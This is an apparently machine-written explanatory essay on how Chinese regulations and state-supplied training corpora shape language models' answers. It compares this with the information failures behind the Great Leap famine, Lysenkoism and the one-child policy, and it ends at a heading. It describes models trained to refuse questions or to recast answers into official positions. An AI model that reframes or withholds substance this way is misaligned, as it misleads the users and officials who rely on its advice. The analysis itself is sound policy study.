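# State-aligned language models as policy advisers, and whether they would repeat the errors of past planning disasters

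## What a state-aligned model is and what Chinese rules require

A language model is a computer program that produces text, such as answers and advice, after training on a very large amount of text. A state-aligned model is one that a developer has trained or filtered, or a government has licensed, so that its answers uphold official doctrine. Official doctrine means the claims and values that a state requires public speech to respect, whether or not they are true. China has the most explicit such rules. Since 2023 its regulators have required public AI services to uphold the "core socialist values". A national standard in force since November 2025 sets the number of test questions a company should prepare and the share of answers that must pass. Chinese officials also have instructions to use language models in their own work.

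During the famine of 1959 to 1961, Chinese leaders based decisions on reports that flattered official doctrine, in a system where few subordinates dared to contradict it. With the two policies together, an official who asks a state-aligned model about grain procurement might get advice with the same gaps. But a rule that stops a chatbot from insulting the Party does not necessarily make it wrong about fertiliser. Much depends on what the rules cover and at what stage of a model's development they apply.

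### How developers build a language model

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers text from websites, books, newspapers and other sources, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Developers don't enter facts by hand, so what a finished model can produce about wheat yields or the year 1959 depends on which documents were included, how many of them made a given claim, and how they worded it.

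A model fresh from pre-training continues text but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce five more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples of requests with good replies, and then on ratings that mark one reply as better than another. Fine-tuning uses much less data than pre-training, but it determines how the model answers and whether it answers at all. If enough examples show a polite refusal as the right reply to some type of question, the model will refuse that type of question, even if much of what it learned in pre-training is still in its weights.

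The company usually adds filters to the finished model. One checks the user's question before the model receives it, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. Some filters only look for words on a list, while others are classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories such as "acceptable" and "separatist". Many services also run a web search and give the model the results along with the question, so the choice of searchable sources affects the answer too.

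Political control at these stages can take three forms, each of which harms a model's advice differently. A developer can forbid certain statements. The model then gives a refusal, meaning it declines to address the question, and the user at least learns that something is missing. A developer can also require certain statements, such as the government's position in any answer about Taiwan. This tends to produce reframing, in which the model answers but replaces or recasts the substance with the official position. A reader who knows that position can discount it. Finally, a developer can shape what the model treats as true by choosing its training text so that the official account becomes the most probable one. The answers then contain no refusal or stock phrase to reveal the control, and the company's own engineers may not notice it.

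### The twelve values and the 2023 Measures

The Chinese Communist Party lists twelve core socialist values. SHINE's news report *Guidelines stress importance of socialist values* groups them into goals for the nation, society and the individual, and says the Party's guidelines for promoting them call for teaching them in every school. In the translation printed by China Daily (2025), the national goals are prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony. The goals for society are freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law, and those for the individual are patriotism, dedication, good faith and amity. The Party's own text, in DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Fostering and Practicing the Socialist Core Value View*, describes promoting the values as "a strategic task".

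The list doesn't work as a software specification, because no engineer can measure how much amity an answer contains. Few governments would object to most of the words. In AI regulation, the values have force because regulators have attached prohibitions to them.

On 10 July 2023, seven state bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) issued China's first rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. AGORA provides an unofficial English text. Providers must uphold the core socialist values, and their services must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. Providers must also make their output more accurate and reliable.

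Zou and Zhang, legal scholars in Sydney and Beijing, say the Measures target the risks of public-facing services, above all risks from information content. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A model that a ministry runs only for its own staff therefore does not obviously fall under them.

For public-facing services, the Measures rely on filing duties in earlier rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI law from the firm Han Kun, describes these duties in the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the January 2023 rules on synthetic media. Both sets of rules require filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot. A generative AI service of this kind must file, or register,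 with the internet regulator before it launches.

### National standard GB/T 45654-2025

The Measures set duties, but the thresholds are in GB/T 45654-2025, a standard that two state agencies issued on 25 April 2025 and that took effect on 1 November. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the full text into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). GB/T standards are recommended, not compulsory, and both appendices are labelled "for reference". But the introduction lists filing among the activities the standard supports, so a company that wants to launch has good reason to meet the thresholds. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET is sceptical that the stricter parts will be enforced, given "cutthroat competition and rapid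 model iteration" in the Chinese industry.

Appendix A lists 31 safety risks in five groups. Four of the groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable output in sensitive services such as medicine and finance. The remaining group, A.1, is where doctrine comes in. Its title refers to content that violates the core socialist values, and it has eight entries:

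- incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system;
- harm to national security, the national interest or the national image;
- incitement of separatism, or damage to national unity and social stability;
- promotion of terrorism or extremism;
- promotion of ethnic hatred;
- promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography;
- the spreading of false and harmful information;
- other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

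About half of these entries would fit the content policy of an American company. Harm to the "national image" would not, and it is broad enough that it could cover a truthful account of a failed policy. The last entry is deliberately open-ended.

Control begins before training. The provider must sample each data source, which the standard defines as a web domain, a data supplier, an open dataset or the like. If more than 5 percent of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning mainly anything in the first four groups of risks, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection it samples again, with the same limit. The rule excludes whole sources rather than individual documents. Suppose a provider samples 1,000 articles from a foreign newspaper's site and reviewers object to 60 of them. The provider must then exclude the whole site, including any articles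 on harvests, prices and river levels. This is one of the few places where the text of the standard lets political screening directly remove non-political knowledge. How often this happens depends on how strictly companies count. The standard does allow foreign data if the provider combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, but it gives no ratio.

The remaining data is filtered. For each type of data, an assessor then inspects at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent of them must be clean. The assessor also checks at least a tenth of the total with software, and at least 98 percent of those items must pass.

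For fine-tuning, the standard divides annotation (labelling data or writing sample answers) into two kinds. Functional annotation builds the model's abilities, and its rules must produce data with "authenticity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Safety annotation is meant to make its output safer, and at least one auditor must approve each item. Annotators for both must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws. During training, output safety must also be one of the main measures of the model's quality.

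The provider then prepares four collections of test material.

| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Updates | Sample and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each A.1 risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly | No pass mark of its own |
| Question bank for content | 2,000 questions | 50 for each A.1 and discrimination risk, 20 for each other risk | Monthly | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software; at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
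| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 20 for each A.1 and discrimination risk | Monthly | 300 questions; refusal rate of 95% or more |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 20 for each topic, among them China's system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs | Monthly | 300 questions; refusal rate of 5% or less |

The 90 percent mark applies to the model's raw output, because the standard defines model-generated content as original content before any further processing. On a plain reading, a company therefore cannot pass by filtering an unaligned model's output and has to change the model itself.

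The minimums also leave companies a good deal of room, so two companies can both comply and still restrict different content. Eight A.1 risks at 200 keywords each and nine discrimination risks at 100 each come to 2,500 keywords, a quarter of the library. The company chooses the other 7,500. In the content bank, the minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions.

The two refusal tests matter most for an adviser because they create opposing pressures. A model that refuses every question about Chinese politics fails, since it may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions on topics such as the country's system and history. The standard requires that, apart from obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to draw out illegal content, "all other questions shall be answered". Yet the answers must also avoid harm to the national image and the other A.1 risks. No clause dictates wording, but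 a company that must meet both requirements will find it safest to have its model give the official position on delicate subjects. An answer that recasts the question in official terms does not count as a refusal, so the standard rewards reframing even though its text only forbids content.

The rules make an exception for specialised models. The provider may leave topics outside the model's field out of the should-answer bank, but must then add them to the questions the model must refuse. An agricultural adviser could therefore refuse to discuss history and still comply with the rules, even though many of the warnings about planning disasters come from the history of Chinese agriculture.

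Under the standard, providers should bring output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and reduce errors. Scientific knowledge and mainstream perception usually agree, but the standard sets no priority between them for cases where they conflict.

### One question, stage by stage

When a user asks a public Chinese chatbot which government decisions caused the famine of 1959 to 1961, official doctrine may already have affected the reply at several points.

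When the developer chose its sources, it may have excluded an overseas site with long accounts of the famine because the site exceeded the 5 percent limit. Domestic histories stayed, and they do cover the subject. The Party's 1981 resolution on its own history blames the errors of the Great Leap Forward, the industrial and farming drive that began in 1958, together with natural calamities and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts. The document filter may then have removed single articles that used words from the keyword library. Pre-training turned the remaining text into probabilities, and at this stage doctrine shapes what the model presents as fact. If most of that text gives the weather and the Soviet Union as much weight as policy, the model's most likely answer will do the same.

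At the next stage, if an annotator wrote or approved a sample answer on the Great Leap, fine-tuning pulled the model towards that answer's wording and omissions. This could teach the model a set statement that no rule required. The compliance team also had to decide whether a question about the famine counted as history, which is on the list of topics the model should answer, or as harm to the national image, which is on the list of grounds for refusal. The choice probably depends on phrasing. A request for the causes of the famine looks like history, while a demand to know how many people the Party killed looks like provocation. An official who wants to understand how procurement quotas failed may therefore get an answer to one version of the question and not the other.

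When a user submits a question, an input filter checks it against the keyword library. Under the standard, providers are to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content, so someone who keeps rephrasing a blocked question runs a small risk of suspension. If the service searches the web, the reply also depends on which sites the search can reach. Staff update the keywords every week and the question banks every month, and their duties include following changes in national policy, so the same question may get a different answer a few months later.

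### Official training text

Screening removes text from a model's training data, and the Chinese state also adds text. *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* (李, 2024), an article by a member of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' library, sets out the state's reasoning. It argues that the political stance of a model's answers depends mainly on its training corpus, and that China should therefore build national corpora that keep to the correct political direction.

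Early efforts to supply politically approved training data were modest. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* describes a dataset that developers could download from the regulator's website after registering, and that might serve as part of a model's training data or help to align it. Its 50 billion tokens would be about a third of one percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained its 2024 model, V3. Later releases have remained small by comparison. The Cyber Security Association of China released version 4.0 of its Chinese internet base corpus in September 2026, and according to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，120GB数据量助力大模型训练和AI发展* (2026) it holds 120 gigabytes, at most some 40 billion Chinese characters.

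The *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, has its own collection of training data, called the "mainstream values corpus". State Media Monitor's *People's Daily* records, from the newspaper's own account, that by June 2026 the corpus contained more than 96 million texts and roughly 790,000 question-and-answer pairs, and that major Chinese developers had deployed it. The texts are a tiny share of the data used in pre-training, but the number of pairs is large for fine-tuning, which uses that format and far less data. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples to fine-tune V3. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the pairs any model has learned from. The newspaper's group also sells compliance services for AI-generated content, so a developer can buy both the approved answers and the check on its model's answers from the same Party organ.

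Its website, 人民网 (People's Daily Online), reported on a working meeting of the alliance behind the corpus in *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026), which compares such text to fuel for large models. On 3 December 2026 the site launched its newest scheme, a platform called "People's Source". 人民网's *“人民信源”发布！构建智能时代信源新生态* (2026) presents the platform as a way to get authoritative information read by machines and accepted by models. The title of a speech at the launch, 人民网's *把权威信源，注入每一次“AI的回答”* (2026), translates as "Inject authoritative sources into every 'AI answer'". If the platform works as advertised, official text could enter a reply when a user asks a question, whatever the model had learned before.

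Official text gets into models even without any such programme. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report, across six studies, that government control of the media in many countries already affects models' output through their training data. For China, they searched CulturaX, an open training corpus. The companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains that they split each Chinese document into five-word sequences and counted a match when these overlapped enough with scripted state news or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's study app. A model trained on Chinese web pages can therefore pick up the official wording even if its developer knows nothing of the core socialist values.

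### Filing and its reach

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to a notice from the regulator, 国家网信办, titled *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications call an already filed model through a programming interface, so they only had to register with a local office. They must display the name and filing number of that model. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

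A registered application takes on the alignment of the model it calls. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks as well as converse, would likewise fall under registration if it serves the public through a filed model. On 10 April 2026, five bodies announced separate rules for chatbots that imitate a person or a companion. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that these rules extend a provider's security duties from deployment through operation and upgrades to the end of the service. The September and October filings include one service of this type.

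Regulators do act against products already on the market. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The number of non-compliant products is more than ten times the number of filed services, which suggests that many small products are not on the filing list. CSET's doubt about enforcement looks more persuasive for those products than for the large developers whose models officials are likely to encounter.

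### No required economics

The rules prescribe no economic theory. The twelve values include prosperity but no method for achieving it. The list of 31 risks does not mention planning, markets, state ownership, output targets or crop yields, and the topics for the should-answer bank do not include the economy. GB/T 45654-2025 contains nothing like the official doctrine on how closely to plant rice that a Chinese agronomist had to take into account in 1958. A model could pass every test in the standard and still report that a subsidy had failed or that a province's grain figures were inconsistent.

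The text does not guarantee that it would. A company can mistake bad economic news for harm to the national image, or a disputed statistic for false and harmful information, and it decides what goes into most of its own keyword library. A cautious compliance team could apply the rules well beyond their wording. Researchers can look for this effect, called spillover, in answers to questions that the rules were not aimed at.

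## How doctrine contributed to past planning disasters

In 1958 China's official doctrine included an economic theory and even specified how deep farmers should plough. Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward that year to overtake British industry within fifteen years, and the Party merged farming cooperatives into giant communes. Grain output fell by about 15 percent in 1959 and by about as much again in 1960, and the famine lasted until 1961. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) cites estimates of 16 to 30 million deaths, while an overview from the Association for Asian Studies gives a range of 23 to 55 million.

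Four causes recur in accounts of the famine. The doctrine contained a false premise about farming. Local officials sent their superiors false reports that agreed with it. The Party punished people who objected, and nobody outside the chain of command could check the figures. In 1958 these causes reinforced one another, but a government can have one without the rest. A language model could also reproduce only some of them, so it matters how much damage each did.

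### The false premise

Mao's government believed that collective farming would make Chinese agriculture far more productive. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) traces this belief to Soviet economic ideology, which held that pooling small plots makes large-scale mechanised farming possible. In a speech of July 1955, Mao argued that agriculture could not supply the grain and raw materials that factories needed unless it leapt from small farms with animal-drawn tools to large mechanised ones. Harvests grew between 1953 and 1957 while collectivization went ahead, which seemed to support his view, but the evidence was weak because harvests might have grown anyway.

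The plan followed from the premise that farms would soon produce much more with fewer workers, which would let the state move workers into industry and collect more grain to feed them. In 1958 the state recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities. It raised investment from 24.9 percent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 percent in 1959, with most of the money going to heavy industry. But collectivization had lowered productivity, as An and colleagues argue, so farms had less to spare as the state took more of their workers and grain.

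Doctrine also covered farming technique. Urban officials sent out pamphlets telling farmers to sow far more seed than usual, plough deeply and use a lot of fertiliser. Many farmers knew better and quietly ignored them. Others had no choice. The Association for Asian Studies describes farmers who had to dig a hole the size of a swimming pool and pour all their seed grain into it.

### The reported yields of 1958

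On 8 June 1958, officials in a commune in Henan province announced a wheat harvest of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare (a jin is half a kilogram and a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare). China's actual average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare, calculated from the output and acreage that Fan and colleagues report. Claims for wheat rose to 2,394 jin per mu three days later, 4,353 in Hubei on 18 June, 5,103 in Hebei on 30 June, and 8,585 on 22 September in Qinghai, a cold province on the Tibetan plateau. Claims for rice rose even higher, from 3,275 jin per mu in Fujian in July to 60,437 in Guangdong by 5 September, which is about 450 tonnes per hectare, or 45 kilograms per square metre.

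People called these announcements "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. They might have done little harm as propaganda, but provinces also inflated the totals they sent to Beijing. Fan and colleagues compared reported with actual output for 22 provinces and found that all of them over-reported.

| Province | Reported output, 1958 (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) | Over-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
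| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 307.8% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177.5% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100.4% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83.3% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4% |
| All 22 provinces | 417.4 | 185.7 | 125% |

Jilin, the most honest, specialised in heavy industry and had less to prove in grain.

The leaders in Beijing doubted these figures. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, gave Mao an estimate that allowed for exaggeration, putting the harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteeing 375 million in the worst case. The true figure was about 200 million. Tan knew that his subordinates were lying, but without honest reports he could not work out how much to correct for it, and even his worst case was nearly double the real harvest.

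China's leaders acted on the imaginary surplus. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with so much grain, and he proposed sowing less of it to rest the soil. The area under grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 128 million in 1958 and 116 million in 1959. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tons in 1959, the most in any year of the 1950s and 1960s. That was more than 40 percent of the grain that the central government moved out of the provinces that year. In 1960, when the most people died, net exports were still about 2.7 million tons.

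The state also used the reports to set quotas for procurement, the compulsory sale of grain to the state. Until 1957 it had based each quota on a normal yield fixed for three years. In 1958 it switched to the output expected in the coming year. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites an estimate that the state claimed 80 to 90 percent of grain above local needs. At 80 percent, a village that needed 80 tons to live on and harvested 100 would owe 16 tons and keep 84. If its leaders reported 200 tons, the surplus on paper would be 120 tons, so the village would owe 96 and keep 4. Few places gave up that much, but between 1957 and 1959 the amount of grain the state took rose by 40 percent while output fell by 13 percent.

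### What happened to critics

Many officials could see that the figures were absurd, but they had also just seen the Party punish its critics. In 1957, after inviting open comment on its policies, the Party launched the Anti-Rightist Campaign against those who had responded. It branded about half a million people as "rightists", and many lost their jobs or were sent to labour camps. Criticism of grain procurement was one of the main grounds for the label.

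He and Wu tested whether this fear made the famine worse. They used official county histories to find the number of people purged in 1,389 Chinese counties, an average of 180 per county, and compared counties before and after 1958. They counted grain extraction as excessive if procurement left less than 165 kilograms per person a year, roughly a subsistence ration. A county with 226 victims (the 75th percentile) was 11 percentage points more likely to suffer excessive extraction during the Great Leap than a county with 55 (the 25th percentile), and its death rate was about 8 percent higher. Officials in heavily purged counties were also more likely to report inflated harvests, and they inflated them by more. He and Wu found no sign that the purge had put a different kind of person in charge, so fear seems to have changed how the same sort of officials behaved.

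Mao attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, until they confessed to having been too cautious. The Party removed cautious provincial leaders, including the head of Henan, and promoted enthusiasts. At a meeting in Lushan in 1959, the defence minister Peng Dehuai gave Mao a respectful private letter that criticised waste, false reporting and radicalism but did not mention famine. In response, Mao made the assembled leaders choose between the two of them, and Peng spent the rest of the Great Leap under house arrest. Local officials went on reporting high yields as their own harvests fell.

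### Nobody could check

Local officials' false reports would have mattered less if Beijing had had another source of information. In a market economy, the price of rice rises when rice runs short, so a minister can detect a shortage without relying on anyone's report. But China had closed its private grain markets in 1953 and set prices by plan. The press celebrated record yields. Leaders toured the countryside, but local officials staged what they saw, and along Mao's route they transplanted crops from other fields to make the fields look impossibly dense.

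The state did have a statistical service, but its local bureaus answered to local governments. Its national director, Xue Muqiao, later wrote in his memoirs that he had advised provincial bureau heads to report whatever agricultural figures their provincial leaders wanted, and to keep the real ones to themselves in case the central government asked for them later. So at least some accurate figures remained in government offices during the famine while the government based decisions on false ones.

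China's leaders learned the scale of the disaster only when they bypassed their own hierarchy. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders hid the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao heard about Xinyang on 24 October 1960. He sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they found. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in early 1961 in his native Hunan. Grain imports rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 5.81 million tons in 1961.

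### Who knew of the famine, and when

This account assumes that leaders in Beijing did not know how bad things were. Fan and colleagues could not observe what Mao knew, so they inferred it from two decisions about grain by different people.

The central government decided how much grain each province had to send out for other provinces and for export. Provincial officials, from 1958, decided how much of the remaining grain to sell back to hungry villages. If Beijing knew that a province was starving, it should have taken less from it. If provincial officials knew, they should have sold more back. The economists used data on each province from 1954 to 1966 and estimated, in simplified notation,

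y(i,t) = Σₛ βₛ · famine(i,t) · Iₛ + γ · X(i,t) + province effect + year effect + error.

y is either the grain transferred out of province i in year t or the grain sold back within it, relative to its 1955–57 average. I is 1 in year s and 0 otherwise, so each year has its own coefficient βₛ, which shows how strongly grain flows responded to the famine in that year. X stands for population, urbanisation, procurement and rainfall. One measure of famine is how far the harvest fell below its 1955–57 average, based on statisticians' later corrected figures. With that measure, the coefficients can be expressed in tons.

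| Year | Change in grain sent out, per 100 tons of lost harvest | Change in grain sold back to villages, per 100 tons of lost harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | 28 fewer | 22 more |
| 1956 (floods) | 29 fewer | 26 more |
| 1958 | no clear change | 13 more |
| 1959 | no clear change | 15 more |
| 1960 | no clear change | 11 more |
| 1961 | 12 fewer | 5 more |

In the flood years, Beijing cut its grain demands on the provinces that had lost crops, but it did not do so in 1959 and 1960, although provincial officials were already selling more grain back to the villages. Fan and colleagues repeated the analysis with three measures based on people instead of crops: death rates, the number of surviving children born in each year, and child deaths from a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women. By all three measures, Beijing took more grain in 1959 from provinces where the famine was worse.

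The same pattern could also mean that Beijing knew and let people starve. Fan and colleagues find this hard to believe because the Party drew its support from peasants, state granaries held 16.5 million tons in 1960, and Mao reversed most of the policies once the facts were out. Those points are reasonable, but they don't settle how much Mao knew. A few local reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The central government expressed concern and told the local officials to find a solution themselves, and a few months later the same officials reported that the problem was under control. Calling the leaders "unaware" is therefore a little too strong, since they had warnings but asked the people with the most to hide whether the warnings were true. Local officials also had an approved explanation for missing grain, that peasants were hoarding it, and they ransacked homes to find it.

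### How much each explanation leaves to doctrine

Economists disagree about which link in this chain did the most damage. *The Great Leap Forward*, by Li and Yang, attributes 61 percent of the fall in grain output to two policies, the diversion of labour and land to industry and excessive procurement. Procurement reduced the next harvest because it left peasants too hungry to do a full day's work. The 2001 draft of the study, by An and colleagues, had put the two policies' share above 80 percent. It attributed 51.7 percent of the fall to procurement, 28.6 to diversion, 17.5 to the communal dining halls and 16.2 to the weather, with greater use of modern inputs such as fertiliser offsetting 15.8. The drop from above 80 to 61 percent between versions suggests that such estimates are not very firm. Both versions treat the weather, which official accounts have stressed, as a contributor but not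 the main cause.

This explanation gives doctrine the largest role, though only indirectly. The percentages measure how policies affected harvests. To infer a belief from those policies, the economists rely on a model of a planner who is impatient for industry and expects collectives to be far more productive. A planner who simply cared more about steel than about peasants might have made many of the same choices for a year or two.

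*Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2019) offers more direct evidence. From 1958 the central government assigned most counties unrealistically high yield targets based on their location. Liu and Zhou compared counties across the boundaries between target zones, assuming that neighbours otherwise had similar soil and weather, and found that the radical targets led to excessive procurement and famine. In their account, the central government set some of the unrealistic figures itself, and local officials then had to live up to them.

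Meng, Qian and Yared, whose argument Fan and colleagues discuss at length, explain the famine with hardly any appeal to doctrine. Villages on average kept enough grain to prevent a severe famine, yet more people died in the regions that grew more food per head. They attribute this to rigid quotas, which the state set from past harvests and did not adjust. For example, suppose everyone in two counties needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. One county normally grows 400 kilograms per head and the other 250, and the state has set quotas at 80 percent of the expected surplus, or 160 and 40. Then both harvests fall by 30 percent. The more productive county grows 280, delivers 160 and keeps 120, while the other grows 175, delivers 40 and keeps 135. The more productive county can therefore end up with less food even if nobody lies or holds foolish beliefs.

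Fan and colleagues answer that the quotas had not been rigid before. After the floods of 1954, Beijing cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent grain to the province. They argue that the system stopped adjusting only in 1959 and 1960, because Beijing no longer knew what adjustments were needed. The flood comparison is helpful but imperfect, because officials report floods, which are easy to see and nobody's fault, while reporting a poor harvest during the Great Leap looked like admitting failure. Rigid rules probably made the famine worse in the best farming regions, but they do not explain why Beijing exported more grain or told farmers to plant less.

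Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, emphasized career incentives. Some provincial leaders were full members of the Party's Central Committee, while others were only alternates and had much more to gain from promotion. Kung and Chen found that provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 percent higher, and that political rank explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate. These findings are widely cited, but they are now weak evidence. According to the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023), the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership, and again found that rank affected procurement. Ambition plausibly played some part, but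 the size of its effect is uncertain.

Career incentives, which Kung and Chen present as an alternative to ideology, are hard to separate from it, because an ambitious official exaggerates in whatever direction the leader rewards, and in 1958 doctrine set that direction. Comparisons between provinces or counties can explain why one did worse than another, but they miss the effect of a belief that every official had to profess, or a fear that every official shared, because it affects all places at once. The modest effects that He and Wu found for purges, for example, do not include the fear that a national campaign spread to every county. Similarly, Liu and Zhou could estimate some of the effect of doctrine only because the targets varied from place to place.

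The timing of the deaths roughly shows how the mistaken theory of farming and the false reports combined. Fan and colleagues put excess deaths at 4.08 million in 1959, 10.12 million in 1960 and 2.12 million in 1961. The theory did much to create the shortage, but most of the deaths came while the reports were still false. Deaths fell sharply once Beijing knew and sent relief, even though villages kept less grain per head in 1961 than in any of the three years before. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since the weakest people had already died and the communes were abandoning their worst practices. Even so, a government with the same theory but honest reports would probably have had a bad harvest in 1959 and a much smaller famine.

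### Lysenko's biology

Some of China's farming methods in 1958 came from the Soviet Union. Fourie's *What was the Great Leap Forward?* describes two of them, close planting and deep ploughing. Close planting was based on the claim that plants of the same species do not compete with one another, and deep ploughing on the belief that seed sown up to two metres deep would grow stronger roots.

The claim about competition was a favourite of Trofim Lysenko, a Ukrainian agronomist. He made his name in the late 1920s with vernalization, the chilling of moist seed before sowing so that winter grain will ripen from a spring planting. The effect is real, but Lysenko promised that it would raise yields across the country. Much of his evidence came from questionnaires filled in by collective farm managers, who had the same reasons to please as officials in Henan did later. He later denied the existence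 of genes and taught that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. This suited the doctrine that nature, and people, could be remade by changing their conditions.

Soviet geneticists had experimental evidence on their side, but the Party backed their opponent, Lysenko. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, who had built one of the world's great seed collections, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which ended the debate. After that, a Soviet adviser who knew the correct biology could not safely share it. Institutes dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics, which did not fully return until the mid-1960s. False reports helped Lysenko's ideas spread, but the ideas lasted so long because the Party had settled a scientific question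 by decree.

China's biologists got more freedom somewhat earlier, when the Party allowed them to teach standard genetics again after a 1956 conference in Qingdao. But two years later Mao's eight-point charter for agriculture included close planting, so farmers still had to follow a theory that scientists were free to dispute.

Doctrine did not overrule every science. In 1949 Soviet officials cancelled a conference meant to impose doctrine on modern physics, as Lysenko had done in genetics. By most accounts they cancelled it because the physicists building the atomic bomb needed relativity and quantum mechanics. Errors in physics would have become obvious at the test site within months, much sooner than errors in agronomy, which farm statistics could obscure for years.

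### The one-child policy

China's weapons scientists had similar protection under Mao, and one of them, the missile guidance specialist Song Jian, later contributed to a different kind of disaster, the one-child policy of 1980. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in work published from 2003 onwards, traced the policy largely to him. On a trip to Europe in 1978, Song came across computer models of population and resources, in the spirit of the Club of Rome's warnings about limits to growth, and saw that they used mathematics like his own.

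Song worked in control theory, in which engineers describe how a system changes over time and then work out which inputs will steer it to a target. His group treated the population as the system and the average number of children per woman as the input they could adjust. They started with the number of people at each age, applied death rates to move each group forward a year, added births, and repeated the calculation for each year of a century. At three children per woman, the level of the mid-1970s, the model projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080. The group estimated from food and water supplies that the country could comfortably support 650 to 700 million. To approach that figure within a century, most couples would have to stop at one child for decades.

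Little of China's one-child policy came from old doctrine. Marxists had long held that overpopulation was a problem of capitalism, and Mao had at times treated a large population as a strength. The weaknesses lay in the assumptions behind Song Jian's population model, not in false reports or in his arithmetic, which was mostly sound. The model treated fertility as a variable the state could set, with no term for a farmer's need for a son to support him in old age, or for what officials would do to women who refused. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out some 20 million sterilisations, many under compulsion, and by the 2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls.

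Greenhalgh may give the models too much credit. Party leaders were already pressing for one child per couple in 1979, before Song's projections appeared in the newspapers, and fertility had fallen by more than half during the 1970s under a milder policy. The projections may have hardened a choice that politicians were already making. The projections were persuasive partly because few people could dispute them. The Party had abolished sociology as a university subject in 1952 and hounded the economist Ma Yinchu out of the presidency of Peking University in 1960 after he called for birth control. When Song arrived with computers and the prestige of the missile programme, China had only a handful of demographers, and most of them worked by hand.

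Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial Party school in Shanxi, did object. At a conference in December 1979, he warned that a one-child rule would leave the country with too many old people, and proposed allowing two children per couple, born late and spaced well apart. The leadership adopted the one-child rule anyway, but in 1985 it let him try his proposal in one rural county, Yicheng. Over the following decades, Yicheng's population grew more slowly than the country's, but the national policy lasted until the end of 2015.

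## The case that state-aligned advisers would repeat these errors

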